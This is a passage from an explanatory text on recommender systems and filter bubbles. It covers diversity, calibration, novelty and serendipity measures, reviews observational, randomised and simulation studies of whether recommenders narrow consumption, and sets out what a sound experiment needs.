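| Both watch 5 romance and 5 action | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both watch 9 romance and 1 action | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same ratio, although the viewers in the last row watch almost nothing but romance. The ratio measures how much viewing differs from person to person, so a service that shows everyone the same narrow range scores zero. Anwar and colleagues cover that case with a separate score for homogenisation, which rises when both kinds of diversity are low.

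Their simulation had 1,000 users and ran for 100 rounds, with a catalogue that began with 10 items and gained 5 each round. Every user had a favourite point on the genre line, and every item had a genre and a quality. The value of an item to a user was its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's favourite point. Users had only rough estimates of an item's genre and quality, and treated the recommendation as one more clue when they picked an item each round. The researchers compared seven versions, running each 15 times. One gave no recommendations. Three gave true information about the items' genre, quality, or both. The other three used past consumption, either as a simple count of plays, a count that gave more weight to similar users, or a combination of the two.

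The versions based on past consumption weakened the filter-bubble effect compared with no recommendations, almost entirely by making users more alike. Most users' tastes lay near the middle of the genre line, so items there got the most plays, which led the system to promote them further. Within-user diversity hardly changed on average, but users with mainstream tastes consumed a narrower range than before, while users with unusual tastes consumed a wider one.

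True information about genre strengthened the effect, whether or not users also learned the items' quality. Users who knew exactly which items suited them chose items close to their favourite point, so each user's choices became narrower and differed more from other users' choices. True information about quality alone weakened the effect, because users would go far from their usual genre for something good. A high ratio can therefore be a sign that recommendations give people accurate information about what they like. Anwar and colleagues don't argue for raising or lowering the ratio, and think the right level depends on the service.

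The ratio can be misleading by itself. One of the new algorithms tested promoted less mainstream items, which raised both kinds of diversity. Between-user diversity rose proportionally more, so the measured filter-bubble effect increased even though the average user was consuming a wider range of items. Anyone who uses the ratio should also report its two parts.

Representing genre as a single line is also a severe simplification, because someone who watches only items from the two ends can have the same average as someone who watches only items from the middle. The users are also simulated, and they weigh quality and genre by a fixed formula.

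On real services, recommendations have changed individual and overall diversity in opposite directions, so whether they reduce diversity depends on which level is measured. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment with about 900,000 Spotify subscribers in seventeen countries. Personalised recommendations led them to play more podcasts, but each person's podcasts became less varied while those of the whole audience became more varied. The survey also describes a sales study in which collaborative filtering led individual customers to buy a wider variety, while total sales became more concentrated.

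### Broad categories and fine ones

A feed can cover several broad interests and still be repetitive within each. Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024), in *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, call this a deep filter bubble. Their example is a user who at first sees a variety of sports, then only soccer, then only one team. Counting broad categories would miss this narrowing because all of these items would be classed as "sports".

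Researchers examined a year of viewing by 400,000 people who all joined a large Chinese short-video platform on the same day. The platform labels each video at three levels, with 58 broad categories, 326 middle ones and just over 500 fine ones. The researchers measured coverage, the share of the categories at each level that a user saw in a week.

They found something closer to the reverse of their example. Towards the end of the year, users' coverage of the broad categories fell, coverage of the middle level rose, and coverage of the fine level stayed roughly constant. They illustrate this with a user who might start with games, films and music and end up mostly with games, but with four or five types of game. Most users saw less than a tenth of the middle and fine categories in a week. That figure is low partly because someone who never watches sports videos cannot see any of the subcategories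 of sport.

The researchers also made two of the choices described earlier. They left out videos that users had skipped at once, so their measure of "exposure" partly reflects consumption. They counted users as in a bubble at a given level if they saw fewer categories than the median user that week. Under that rule, no more than half of users can be in a bubble, and the share would not change if everyone's feed narrowed at the same rate. Their finding that the overall share stayed largely constant is therefore weak evidence of whether feeds narrowed.

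*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites this work as showing that variety across broad categories can mask convergence within fine ones. The year of data is weak evidence for the convergence, but the masking is easy to show with an example. Suppose list A consists of five romantic comedies and five period romances. If the categories are genres, the list has no variety. If they are subgenres, it is split evenly between two categories, just as list C is split between two genres. The 2026 paper looks at a finer level than any named category. It studies recommenders that generate a code for each item piece by piece, starting with broader groupings, and finds concentration in these codes, which older systems don't have.

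### Scoring the three lists

The most common measure of a single list's variety is intra-list distance, the average distance between all pairs of items in it:

intra-list distance = sum of the distances between all pairs ÷ number of pairs

Some researchers report the opposite measure, intra-list similarity. Both measures need a rule for how far apart two items are. The simplest rule for the example is a distance of 1 between films of different genres and 0 between films of the same genre. Ten films make 45 pairs. List B has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a romance and an action film, so it scores 21/45 = 0.47. List C has 25 such pairs and scores 0.56. List A has none and scores 0.

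Entropy uses only the shares of the categories. If q(g) is the share of the list in genre g, then

entropy = −Σ q(g) log₂ q(g)

This measure is 0 when everything belongs to one category and reaches its maximum when all categories have equal shares. Coverage is simpler, since it is just the number of categories that appear, or that number divided by the total available. *PersonaAct* (2026) audited Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, by having simulated users with new accounts watch videos and counting the distinct categories in each stretch of 50. The number fell as the sessions went on. Keeping the stretches the same length matters because a longer list nearly always covers more categories.

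Calibration compares the list with a target, normally the user's own history. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Steck measures the gap between them with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If p(g) is the share of genre g in the history, the gap is

calibration gap = Σ p(g) ln [p(g) ÷ q̃(g)], where q̃(g) = 0.99 q(g) + 0.01 p(g)

A gap of 0 means a perfect match. The small adjustment in q̃ keeps the gap finite when a list leaves out a genre the user has watched. For list A, q̃ is 0.997 for romance and 0.003 for action, so the gap is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.997) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.003) = −0.25 + 1.38 = 1.13.

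| Measure | List A (10 romance) | List B (7 romance, 3 action) | List C (5 romance, 5 action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genres covered | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Intra-list distance | 0 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Entropy | 0 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Calibration gap (lower is better) | 1.13 | 0 | 0.08 |

List A scores best on accuracy, list B on calibration, and list C on intra-list distance and entropy. All of these scores are correct, but they measure different properties, so a developer who can choose the measure after seeing the lists can justify any of the three. Steck notes a similar problem in research, where algorithms for diversity do well on the measure their designers had in mind but not necessarily on others.

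Lists B and C are close together on every measure in the table, and list A is far from both. A reader can therefore identify list A as the outlier without deciding whether calibration or diversity is the better aim.

Neither intra-list distance nor entropy depends on the order of the films. If list C starts with its five romances and the screen fits only five titles, the viewer sees a shorter version of list A. Steck's formula accounts for order by giving films near the top more weight in a genre's share of the list.

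### What the calibration gap misses

The gap is designed to protect small interests, so recommending a genre at 1% when the user watches it 2% of the time counts as a larger error than recommending it at 49% instead of 50%. For the 70/30 viewer, the gap is 0.03 for a list with eight romances and two action films, 0.15 with nine and one, and 1.13 with ten and none (list A). The last figure depends heavily on the adjustment in q̃, and would be 1.82 with a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.01. The order of the three lists stays the same, but because the mixing weight affects the size of the gap, it would be a mistake to read 1.13 as "fourteen times worse" than list C's 0.08.

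Real recommenders leave gaps of this kind. Steck trained a conventional model for accuracy on MovieLens data and found an average gap of 0.68 for lists of ten and 0.19 for lists of fifty. Short lists always have trouble matching a history with many genres, so part of the 0.68 is unavoidable. The crowding out was clearest among the tenth of users with the worst-calibrated lists. About 3% of the films they had played were documentaries, but their fifty recommendations contained almost none.

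A more serious limitation is that calibration uses the user's history as the correct target, however that history came about. For a viewer who has played 100 romances and nothing else, list A has a gap of 0, even if the service never showed them any other genre. A system can therefore keep people in a very narrow range for years while remaining perfectly calibrated.

It also penalises attempts to widen that range. Suppose the 70/30 viewer gets seven romances and three documentaries, a genre they have never tried. The gap is 1.38, which is worse than list A's, because the documentaries replace three of list A's romances without adding any of the missing action films.

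Steck acknowledges that calibrated lists may keep users in a filter bubble, and proposes a different target for practical use:

new target = β × general mix + (1 − β) × user's history

The general mix gives every genre some share, either equally or in line with what the average user watches. If the catalogue has ten genres, the general mix is equal and β is 0.2, the target for this viewer is 58% romance, 26% action and 2% for each of the other eight genres. A list of ten would have about six romances, two or three action films, and one or two films from other genres. The viewer's data don't determine β, so someone has to decide how much exploration a list should contain. The calibration gap only measures how far the list is from the target set by that decision.

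### Variety from irrelevant items

Intra-list distance has the opposite weakness: it doesn't depend on what the user likes. List B, which has three action films, would still score 0.47 if they were documentaries. A list with one film from each of ten genres would get the maximum of 1, far above list C. Yet eight of its films would come from genres this viewer has never watched, and its expected number of genre matches would be 1.0, compared with 7.0 for list A. The list would rank just as high on entropy and coverage.

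Measures for a whole service have the same problem. One common version of coverage is the share of the catalogue that the system recommends to at least one user. *Diverse personalized recommendations with uncertainty from implicit preference data* (2019) points out that random recommendations can score very well on this measure and still be useless. It instead uses "correct coverage", which counts an item only if at least one user who was recommended it clicked on it. Slokom (2024), in *How to Diversify any Personalized Recommender?*, also lists the Gini index, which measures how unequally a system distributes its recommendations among items. The index is close to 1 if a few films make up nearly all the recommendations. A service that gave every user the same varied list of films could therefore still have a high Gini index.

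Diversity scores are still useful for comparing lists that are about equally relevant, just as accuracy scores are useful for comparing lists with the same mix of genres. But a higher diversity score is evidence of improvement only if something else shows that the user might want the additional items.

### Novelty and serendipity

A varied list may still contain nothing new to the user. Novelty measures usually use unpopularity as a proxy for newness, assuming that people have already heard of popular films. A common formula averages −log₂ of the share of users who have played each film. A film played by half of all users scores 1, and a film played by one in a thousand scores about 10. The genre counts of lists A, B and C are not enough to calculate this. List A would be the most novel if its romances were obscure and the other lists contained only hits.

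Serendipity is harder to define and measure. Most definitions require a recommendation to be both surprising and relevant, and many add that it must be new to the user. Vente, Peirsman and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, review the usual ways of calculating surprise. One is the distance between the item and the user's history, often based on how rarely the same people consume both. This method ignores popularity, so if the 70/30 viewer has never played an animated film, the year's biggest animated hit counts as surprising even though they have probably heard of it. Another method treats an item as surprising if a simple baseline system would not have recommended it, so the score depends on the baseline. If the baseline recommends the most popular items, a little-known romance that closely resembles everything the viewer has watched counts as surprising.

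Vente and colleagues tested measures of distance from a user's history and difference from a popularity baseline on five datasets, and included a system that recommended items at random. The random system scored highest of the five systems on both measures in every dataset. On MIND, a collection of news-reading records, its ranking accuracy (nDCG) was 0.0006, against 0.53 for the most accurate system. The test is somewhat unfair to the older measures, because it used versions that did not check relevance, whereas the original definition of the baseline measure counted only relevant items. It is good evidence that, without that condition, these measures can rank random recommendations highest.

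Their alternative, also called SPADE, plots every item by its popularity and its similarity to the user's history. Items form a boundary of obvious recommendations if no other item is both more popular and more similar. An item's score is its distance from the nearest point on that boundary. A system earns points only for recommending items that the user chose in the hidden part of the data. For one user who mostly watched dramas, crime films and thrillers, the hidden data included *Retroactive*, a little-known science fiction film from 1997. A system that recommended it would have earned that user's highest score.

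Random and popularity-based systems came last on SPADE in all five datasets, as they should. However, SPADE ranked all five systems in the same order as nDCG in every dataset. The distances between systems differed, but using SPADE instead of nDCG would not have changed anyone's choice of system in this test. This is probably because a system has to make correct predictions before it can score any points. The relevance condition keeps out irrelevant filler but brings back the problem of gaps in the record. The researchers also did not ask any users whether they were surprised.

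### Whether people notice the variety

A list that scores as varied on these measures may not look varied to the person who gets it. Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2022), in *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations*, observe that researchers rarely check this. Researchers often seem to choose a similarity measure because the data for it are available.

In a series of studies with more than 500 participants, Jesse and colleagues showed people lists of films or recipes with different levels of intra-list similarity and asked how diverse the lists seemed. For each, they found a version of the measure that matched people's judgements well. Other versions matched less well, and a version that worked for one did not necessarily work for the other. They concluded that anyone using the measure should first validate it for their application.

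Earlier research that they review suggests that measures of similarity and diversity do not always match what people perceive. When Colucci and colleagues (2016) asked people whether pairs of films were similar, everyone agreed on 62% of the pairs. The best of three algorithms had a precision of 0.55, so nearly half of the pairs it marked as similar did not look similar to people. Trattner and Jannach (2019) found that similarity learned from users' viewing patterns was a good guide to how diverse a list of films looked. For recipes, the best guide was the photograph of the dish. In a study of electronic music by Porcaro and colleagues (2022), the measures matched the perceptions of educated Western listeners aged 18 to 35 particularly well. A measure validated on one audience may therefore fit another less closely.

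Presentation can also affect how varied a list seems. *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an eye-tracking study in which participants perceived more diversity when the interface grouped the recommendations. A streaming service could make list B look more varied by putting its action films in a separate row, without changing any titles or scores in the table.

Robinson's user studies of music recommendations, reported in *People know how diverse their music recommendations should be; why don't we?*, found that listeners had a clear idea of what diversity meant to them, and that accuracy measures did not capture how satisfied they were with a list as a whole. The distances of 0 and 1 used for lists A, B and C are not based on any such studies. Some viewers may feel that a romantic comedy and an action comedy with the same star are more alike than two romances set a century apart. A service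 could test this by showing viewers pairs of lists, asking which looks more varied, and adjusting the distances until the scores agree with the answers.

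## How to separate the recommender's effect from the user's own choices

A diversity score can show that a list is narrow, but not why. If the 70/30 viewer gets list A every evening and stops watching action films, the viewer may still like action films but rarely see them recommended. Or the viewer may have lost interest in them, and the software adjusted its recommendations to match.

Stray and colleagues argue that the question "do recommender systems cause filter bubbles?" is not specific enough to answer. For example, it doesn't specify a baseline. Two researchers can study the same system with the same measure and still disagree because one compares users with their own past and the other compares them with other people.

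### Narrower than what?

Suppose a service follows a large group of viewers who all start with 70% romance and 30% action. After a year of personalised recommendations, action makes up 18% of what they watch. With some invented figures for comparison, three baselines give three answers:

| Baseline | Action's share of viewing | Apparent effect of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| The same viewers a year earlier | 30% | −12 points |
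| Similar viewers who ignored the recommendations, after the same year | 21% | −3 points |
| Randomly chosen viewers with personalisation switched off, after the same year | 24% | −6 points |

Comparing viewers with their own past shows that their viewing changed, but not why. People's tastes shift with age and with the company they keep, and the year's new releases may have included few good action films.

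People who ignored the recommendations had the same catalogue during the same year as people who followed them, so comparing the two groups controls for the effects of both the year and the catalogue. However, the first group chose to ignore the recommendations, so they may differ from the second group in other ways.

The ideal baseline is the same viewer in the same year without the system. Nobody can observe that, but a service can approximate it by choosing at random who gets personalised recommendations. Large random groups start out nearly identical, so the 6-point gap between them is the system's average effect. The experiment can't show whether a particular viewer would have kept watching action films without the system.

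A service can run a second ranking method on a viewer's history and compare the result with the list the viewer actually saw, without showing them the second list. If the second list includes three action films and the viewer's list had none, the choice of method kept those films off the viewer's list. But the service can't compute what the viewer would have watched if shown the second list, and earlier recommendations have already shaped the history that both methods use.

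"Without the system" also needs a definition, because users would still see some list of films, perhaps the newest, the most popular or an editor's selection. Any of these could be narrower than a personalised list.

### Followers and ignorers on MovieLens

The best-known attempt to separate the two causes, *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), used the second baseline. Tien Nguyen and colleagues studied long-term users of MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get recommendations for other films. They had 17 years of records, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

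GroupLens, the University of Minnesota research group that runs the site, reports that it measured how similar two films were from tags describing their content. It used tags because the usual comparison of rating patterns doesn't show whether films are alike in content. It treated a rating as a sign that the user had watched the film.

They discarded each user's first 15 ratings because MovieLens had picked those films to learn the new user's tastes. They also discarded ratings from the next three months, when people might still be rating films they had seen before joining. They then divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and dropped any incomplete block, so a user with 57 remaining ratings would have five blocks.

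The researchers next counted the blocks in which each user had taken a recommendation. They put users who had done so in at least half of their blocks in the "following" group, and users who had never done so in the "ignoring" group. They then compared the variety of films at the beginning and end of each group's history, and finally compared the groups with each other.

The films that MovieLens recommended became slightly less varied over time, and so did the films that users rated. If the researchers had compared users only with their own past, they would have found evidence of a filter bubble. But the range of films narrowed less for users who followed the recommendations than for those who ignored them, and the followers also gave their films higher ratings. In his dissertation, *Enhancing User Experience With Recommender Systems Beyond Prediction Accuracies* (2016), Nguyen adds that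 the recommendations shown to followers were more varied than those shown to ignorers.

Nguyen's explanation, given to Communications of the ACM, is that watching an unfamiliar film risks wasting two or three hours, and a confident prediction that the user will like it makes that risk more acceptable.

That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because users chose whether to follow recommendations. Suppose explorers' variety falls by 1 point over the years and specialists' falls by 3, whether or not they take recommendations. If 80% of followers are explorers and 80% of ignorers are specialists, the followers' average fall is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 points, and the ignorers' is 2.6. The followers narrow less even though the recommender has no effect on anyone.

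Such a difference between the groups is plausible, because Nguyen's dissertation also found that users with different personalities wanted different amounts of variety. Narrowing could also be the cause rather than the effect, since a user whose tastes have settled on one kind of film may stop needing suggestions and so become one of the ignorers.

The users who ignored the recommendations were still using MovieLens, so we can't learn from them what people watch without a recommender. The result also describes MovieLens in 2014 and earlier, when people came specifically to rate films and look for new ones. Still, given this result, we can't conclude that a system narrowed its users' choices just because those choices narrowed while they used it.

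### The same comparison in a shop

Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems*, adapted this design to Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, and got a different result. They collected records from 86,192 users from January to May 2019 and dropped the first two months. They classed 6,183 users as followers, who clicked on something in at least 80% of the recommendation pages they saw, and 6,979 as ignorers, who did so in at most 20%. Each analysis included only the followers and ignorers with enough activity.

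The researchers measured the variety of the recommendations as the average distance between items. For followers, it fell from 1.0945 to 1.0882, about 0.6%. For ignorers, it went from 1.0992 to 1.0989, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Ge and colleagues suggest that followers' clicks give the system more data about their tastes, so it recommends more of the same, while it still recommends a broad range to people it has little data on.

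They also tested whether users' interests had become more fixed. They represented each user by the average of the items they had clicked on or bought, grouped similar users into clusters, and compared the clusters at the start of the period with those at the end. One of their measures, the adjusted Rand index, is 1 if the two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

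For clicks, followers scored 0.0986 and ignorers 0.0765, so followers' interests were somewhat more stable. For purchases, the scores were 0.0648 and 0.0642, which is no real difference. The researchers' explanation is that clicking is free, whereas income and prices limit what people buy. But on a second measure, how well the original clusters still fitted at the end, followers were more stable in both clicks and purchases, so the contrast between the two is less clear than it appears from the first measure alone.

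Ge and colleagues interpret the stability as an echo chamber, but their measures don't establish one, because stable interests need not be narrow. Someone who clicked on 70% clothes and 30% tools in both March and May would count as very stable, even though their interests hadn't narrowed. All the Rand scores are also close to 0, so even the followers' clusters had mostly reshuffled within three months.

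The statistical tests are also weaker than they look. The researchers calculated significance by repeatedly drawing samples from the same users, which shows that the result doesn't depend on a few individuals, but not that new users would behave the same way. The study has the same weakness as the MovieLens one because people again sorted themselves into groups. Followers' recommendations were already less varied than ignorers' in the first block, before the measured change began.

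### How people narrow on their own

Both studies assume that some narrowing would happen anyway. Aridor and colleagues built their simulation to explain why. In it, users drift towards similar items even without recommendations, mainly because watching a film also teaches them something about films like it.

Their smallest example has four films arranged in a ring. Film 0 is next to films 1 and 3, and film 2 is on the far side. The viewer initially expects each film to be worth 0 and happens to watch film 0. If it turns out to be worth 0.5, the viewer expects its two neighbours to be worth 0.25 and film 2 only 0.125. The viewer therefore chooses a neighbour next, and their choices begin to narrow.

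If film 0 is a disappointment, worth −0.5, the expected values become −0.25 for the neighbours and −0.125 for film 2. A viewer who cares only about expected value chooses film 2, on the far side. But the remaining uncertainty (the variance) is lower for the neighbours, at 0.75 compared with 0.94 for film 2, so a viewer who dislikes uncertainty enough will choose a neighbour. Caution can therefore keep someone among films they don't much like.

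The full simulation had 200 items, of which each user consumed 20. Its recommender combined information on how much users in general valued each item with what the individual user already believed, and gave the result to that user. This gave users a reason to try items far from those they knew. When the researchers removed the link between the values of similar items, no user's choices narrowed, with or without recommendations.

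The simulation also included an all-knowing recommender that always picked the best remaining item for each user. Because the things a person likes tend to be similar, even these users consumed a narrower range of items than they would have if similar items had unrelated values. Users without recommendations stayed even closer to familiar items. This extra narrowing came from not knowing what else was good, rather than from taste. No real service can observe what a fully informed user would choose, but the distinction matters when judging one, because a viewer may drift towards romance through their own choices and still be worse served than they could be.

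Aridor and colleagues designed the simulation to explain the MovieLens result, so its agreement with that result is not independent support. They also gave their recommender correct information from the start, whereas a real system has to learn from choices that its own recommendations have influenced. In simulations, this feedback loop can produce narrowing.

The model also explains Jannach and Bauer's point that correctly predicting a choice someone would have made anyway is of little use. A viewer who has just enjoyed *John Wick* can guess without help that they will like the sequel. Aridor and colleagues therefore propose judging a recommendation against what the user would have chosen without it, which requires asking people what they expect of films they haven't seen.

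### Randomising the films

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a later field experiment with over 1,000 MovieLens users. For each user, the researchers randomly divided the 750 films that MovieLens ranked highest into three groups. For six months, the site recommended films only from the first group. The researchers also surveyed users about what they expected of films in the first and second groups, which drew users' attention to the second group without recommending it. The third group was a control.

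| Group of films | Share that users watched |
|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% |
| Brought to the user's attention only | 1.4% |
| Recommended | 3.0% |

Films were assigned to groups at random, so self-selection can't explain the difference. Recommending a film made people more than twice as likely to watch it, and less than half of the increase came from reminding them that it existed. Recommendations also made users more likely to open a film's details page, by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%. When users had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, reports that the effect was particularly strong among less experienced users.

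The experiment shows that the system changes what people watch, so it is hard to attribute all narrowing to users' own choices. It doesn't show the direction of that change, which depends on the mix of films the system recommends. If nine in ten recommended films were romances, and recommendations worked equally well for all genres, about nine in ten of the extra films people watched would be romances. All three groups of films also came from those MovieLens already ranked highly for that user, so comparing them can't show what the ranking left out.

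The researchers also found signs of a delayed effect. Watching a film changed users' beliefs about similar films, as in the simulation, but seeing a recommendation alone did not. A recommendation that leads someone to watch a film could therefore make several similar choices more likely later, and a test that counts only immediate viewing would miss them.

### Randomising the people

To find out whether a system narrows someone's consumption as a whole, a service has to vary the recommendations between people. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports the Spotify podcast experiment that did this and found less variety within each person's listening but more between listeners. How much of that result can be attributed to the recommender depends on the details of the experiment.

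The experiment ran for two weeks in April and May 2019, with 852,937 paying subscribers who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify. All saw a row called "Podcasts to Try", with ten titles, near the top of the home screen. One group got titles that a neural network had picked using their music listening and demographic details. The control group got the ten podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country.

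Personalisation raised the number of podcasts played per user by 28.9%. Almost all the increase came from people who would otherwise have played none. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average variety of categories, measured by entropy, was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. Variety across that group as a whole was 6.0% higher.

Holtz and colleagues state that the 11.5% figure is not a causal effect on users, because personalisation also changed who was listening. Suppose 100 people in the control group listen to podcasts, with an average entropy of 0.80. In the personalised group, 100 similar people listen as they would have without personalisation, also averaging 0.80, and 30 newcomers try a podcast or two, averaging 0.40. The average for all 130 is 0.71, or 11.5% lower, although nobody's listening has narrowed. The real newcomers played about 1.5 podcasts each, which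 left little room for variety. When the researchers included everyone in the experiment and counted non-listeners as having an entropy of 0, personalisation appeared to increase variety, but mostly because more people listened.

The rise in diversity across the audience also depends on the baseline. Control-group users of the same gender, age group and country all saw the same ten podcasts, so almost any personalisation would have made people's listening differ more. The experiment compared a personalised list with a popularity list and had no group without recommendations.

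Holtz and colleagues contrast their result with a randomised retail experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019), which measured the effect of introducing a recommender in a shop. Individual customers bought the same variety of products or more, while the variety of sales as a whole fell. For example, four customers who each buy a different product, A, B, C or D, might all buy A and B once they get recommendations. Each person then buys two products instead of one, but the shop sells only two different products instead of four.

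Holtz and colleagues think the results differ because the experiments used different measures, algorithms and settings. The experiments also had different baselines. Shoppers without recommendations have to find products on their own, so even a list of bestsellers can widen what they buy. Spotify's control group already had such a list. In a third experiment, on a news website, Claussen and colleagues (2019) found that personalisation made each reader's choices less varied, including in sections of the site that weren't personalised.

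Changes in how much people consume can also distort these comparisons. Hosanagar and Miller, in *Who Do We Blame for the Filter Bubble?*, describe research on more than 1,700 iTunes users, whose music overlapped more after they began to receive recommendations. This was partly because they consumed more, and two people who each play twice as many songs are more likely to have some in common. The overlap still increased after the researchers allowed for this, because the recommendations favoured songs that were already popular.

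These results are good evidence that the effect of personalisation varies with the product and with what personalisation is compared with. But they all describe systems that companies ran in 2019 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about what any current recommender does.

### A regression and a simulation

Many people who have to judge a recommender can't run experiments on it. Michiels and colleagues developed a method for this situation in *How should we measure filter bubbles?*, the study of two European news sites where topics became slightly less varied in readers' first weeks. They used regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome.

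In an invented example, a new reader's recommendations cover seven topics on a quiet day, and those of someone who joined six weeks ago cover six. On election day, six weeks later, the figures for a new reader and a six-week reader are five and four, because there is less other news. A researcher who follows only one person, who joined on the quiet day, would see the number of topics fall from seven to four. A regression that includes readers at different stages on the same day can attribute two of the three lost topics to the election and one to time on the site.

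A regression that adjusts for other influences still compares readers with their own past. If a topic disappears from someone's reading, the recommender may have narrowed its recommendations, or the reader may have settled into a few favourite subjects. The regression can adjust only for what the site recorded, and it doesn't provide a comparison group of readers who used the site without the recommender.

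Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, try to remove the user's behaviour from the measure by controlling it. They have a language model play each user twice. In one run, its instructions are to broaden its horizons and choose some items that don't match its tastes. In the other, it relies on the recommender and picks mainly from the top of the list. The system retrains on the simulated choices after each round. The score is

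bubble escape potential = average over all rounds of (categories shown to exploring users ÷ categories shown to passive users)

If exploring users see 60 categories in total in the first round and passive users see 50, the ratio is 1.2. If they see 56 and 40 in the second round, the ratio is 1.4, and the score is the average of the two, 1.3. The researchers treat a low score as a sign of a severe bubble, because trying to get out makes little difference to what the user sees.

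One simulation had 200 users and eight rounds, with the users' tastes based on real records of films and books. The more accurate systems generally had lower scores. On the film data, a model that relies on the order of recent choices included the hidden film in its top twenty for 25.7% of users and scored 1.24. Random recommendations included it for 0.1% and scored 1.35. Replacing 30% of a list with random items slightly lowered the score, which exceeded its original level only when more than about 70% of the items were random.

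The score of 1.35 for random recommendations is puzzling. A random list doesn't respond to anything the user does, so exploring and passive users should see equally varied lists and the score should be 1. It may be higher because the exploring users, who also had the highest activity setting, looked at more pages, which would show them more categories under any system. If so, the score still partly measures how much people browse, which it was meant to exclude.

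The score also doesn't measure how narrow the lists are. A system that shows exploring users 13 categories and passive users 10 scores 1.3, and so does one that shows them 2.6 and 2 on average. Feng and colleagues consider this an advantage because a general increase in variety can't inflate the score, but anyone using it should also report the two counts. The simulated users also only roughly approximate real ones. They matched real users' preferences about 68% of the time and gave one star to 0.1% of films, compared with 5.6% for real users.

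The underlying idea of testing how a system responds when someone tries something new is still useful. If the 70/30 viewer watches three documentaries in a week, a good recommender should offer at least a few more. An auditor could test this on a live service with ordinary accounts and no language model.

### What a defensible test needs

To find out whether its recommender narrows the 70/30 viewer's choices, a service should compare it with the alternative it would actually use. Turning personalisation off measures the effect of personalisation in general. If the service suspects that the ranking crowds out smaller interests, a better comparison is the same system with its lists calibrated to each viewer's history, as in list B.

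The service should then assign viewers to the two versions at random and train each version only on its own group's choices. If both learn from everyone, choices made under one version will affect what the other recommends. The test should last for months. Spotify's test lasted two weeks, and its row of podcasts disappeared as soon as someone played or followed one, so it was unlikely to detect effects that build over time. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider effects of feedback loops as still poorly understood.

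The results should include everyone in each group, whether or not they used the recommendations. The main outcome should therefore make sense for people who watch very little, such as the number of action films played per viewer. Entropy and similar scores are safer as secondary measures, calculated from equal numbers of films. The service should count films viewers found by searching as well as those on the home screen, since a change in one part of a service can affect the others. It should also choose its categories and measures before seeing the results, as Aridor and colleagues did by registering their film experiment in advance.

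The groups must be large enough to detect the effect in question. If action's share of viewing varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a test needs about 6,300 viewers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, and about 175 for a 6-point difference. A test that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one.

Even a large gap between the groups doesn't show whether viewers who stopped watching action films still want them. To find out, the service can pick some of these viewers at random and put three well-chosen action films back near the top of their lists for a few weeks. If they play action films about as often as they used to, they were still interested and the films had been ranked too low for them to notice. If they repeatedly skip the action films but play the romances listed alongside, the narrow list probably reflected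 their taste accurately.

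## How to test what happens over repeated rounds

The filter bubble that Pariser described would build up over years, as each month's recommendations influence users' choices, which the system then uses to make the next month's. Live experiments rarely last that long, and outside researchers seldom have access to a company's data. Most evidence about repeated rounds therefore comes from simulations, in which researchers write rules for how users choose and how the software learns, then let the two interact.

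### The loop, one step at a time

These simulations repeat four steps. The software shows each user a list. The user chooses something from the list or elsewhere. The service records the choice. The software then retrains on the longer record and produces a new list.

The record usually shows what the user played but not what else was on the screen. A romance picked from a list of ten romances therefore looks the same as one picked over five action films, and retraining treats both as equally good evidence of what the user likes.

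Accuracy can therefore rise without any improvement in the software. More predictions may come true because the user had little else to choose from, or because the user's taste has moved towards what the system predicted. In either case, the system would score higher on a held-out test.

### List A, every month

Suppose the viewer with 70 romance and 30 action films now watches ten films a month. Eight come from the home screen, which always shows list A (ten romances). The viewer searches for the other two and picks them according to taste. "Taste for action" here means the share of action films the viewer would pick if both genres were equally easy to find.

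In one version of the example, the viewer's taste never changes, while in the other it moves a tenth of the way each month towards the mix they have just watched. In the first month, that mix is 9.4 romances and 0.6 action films, or 6% action, so the taste for action falls from 30% to 27.6%.

| Months of list A | Fixed taste: taste for action | Fixed taste: action in the record | Drifting taste: taste for action | Drifting taste: action in the record |
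|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 30% | 22% | 20% | 22% |
| 10 | 30% | 18% | 13% | 17% |
| 20 | 30% | 14% | 6% | 12% |

After 20 months, the two viewers' records look similar, but one viewer likes action films as much as ever and the other has almost lost interest in them.

List A also appears to get more accurate. Romances make up 70% of the original record, but 94% of what the viewer watches in the first month of list A. By the twentieth month, the share is still 94% if the viewer's taste is fixed but 99% if it drifts, although the list's genre mix never changes.

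Calibrating to the record at that point would not undo the damage, because 12% or 14% of a ten-film list rounds to only one action film. If the service had shown list B from the start, and the viewer had chosen from it in proportion to its mix, the viewer's taste and record would have stayed the same.

### Loops in which taste cannot change

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied the case in which users' tastes stay fixed. They use "algorithmic confounding" to mean training a system on choices that its own recommendations have influenced, without accounting for that influence.

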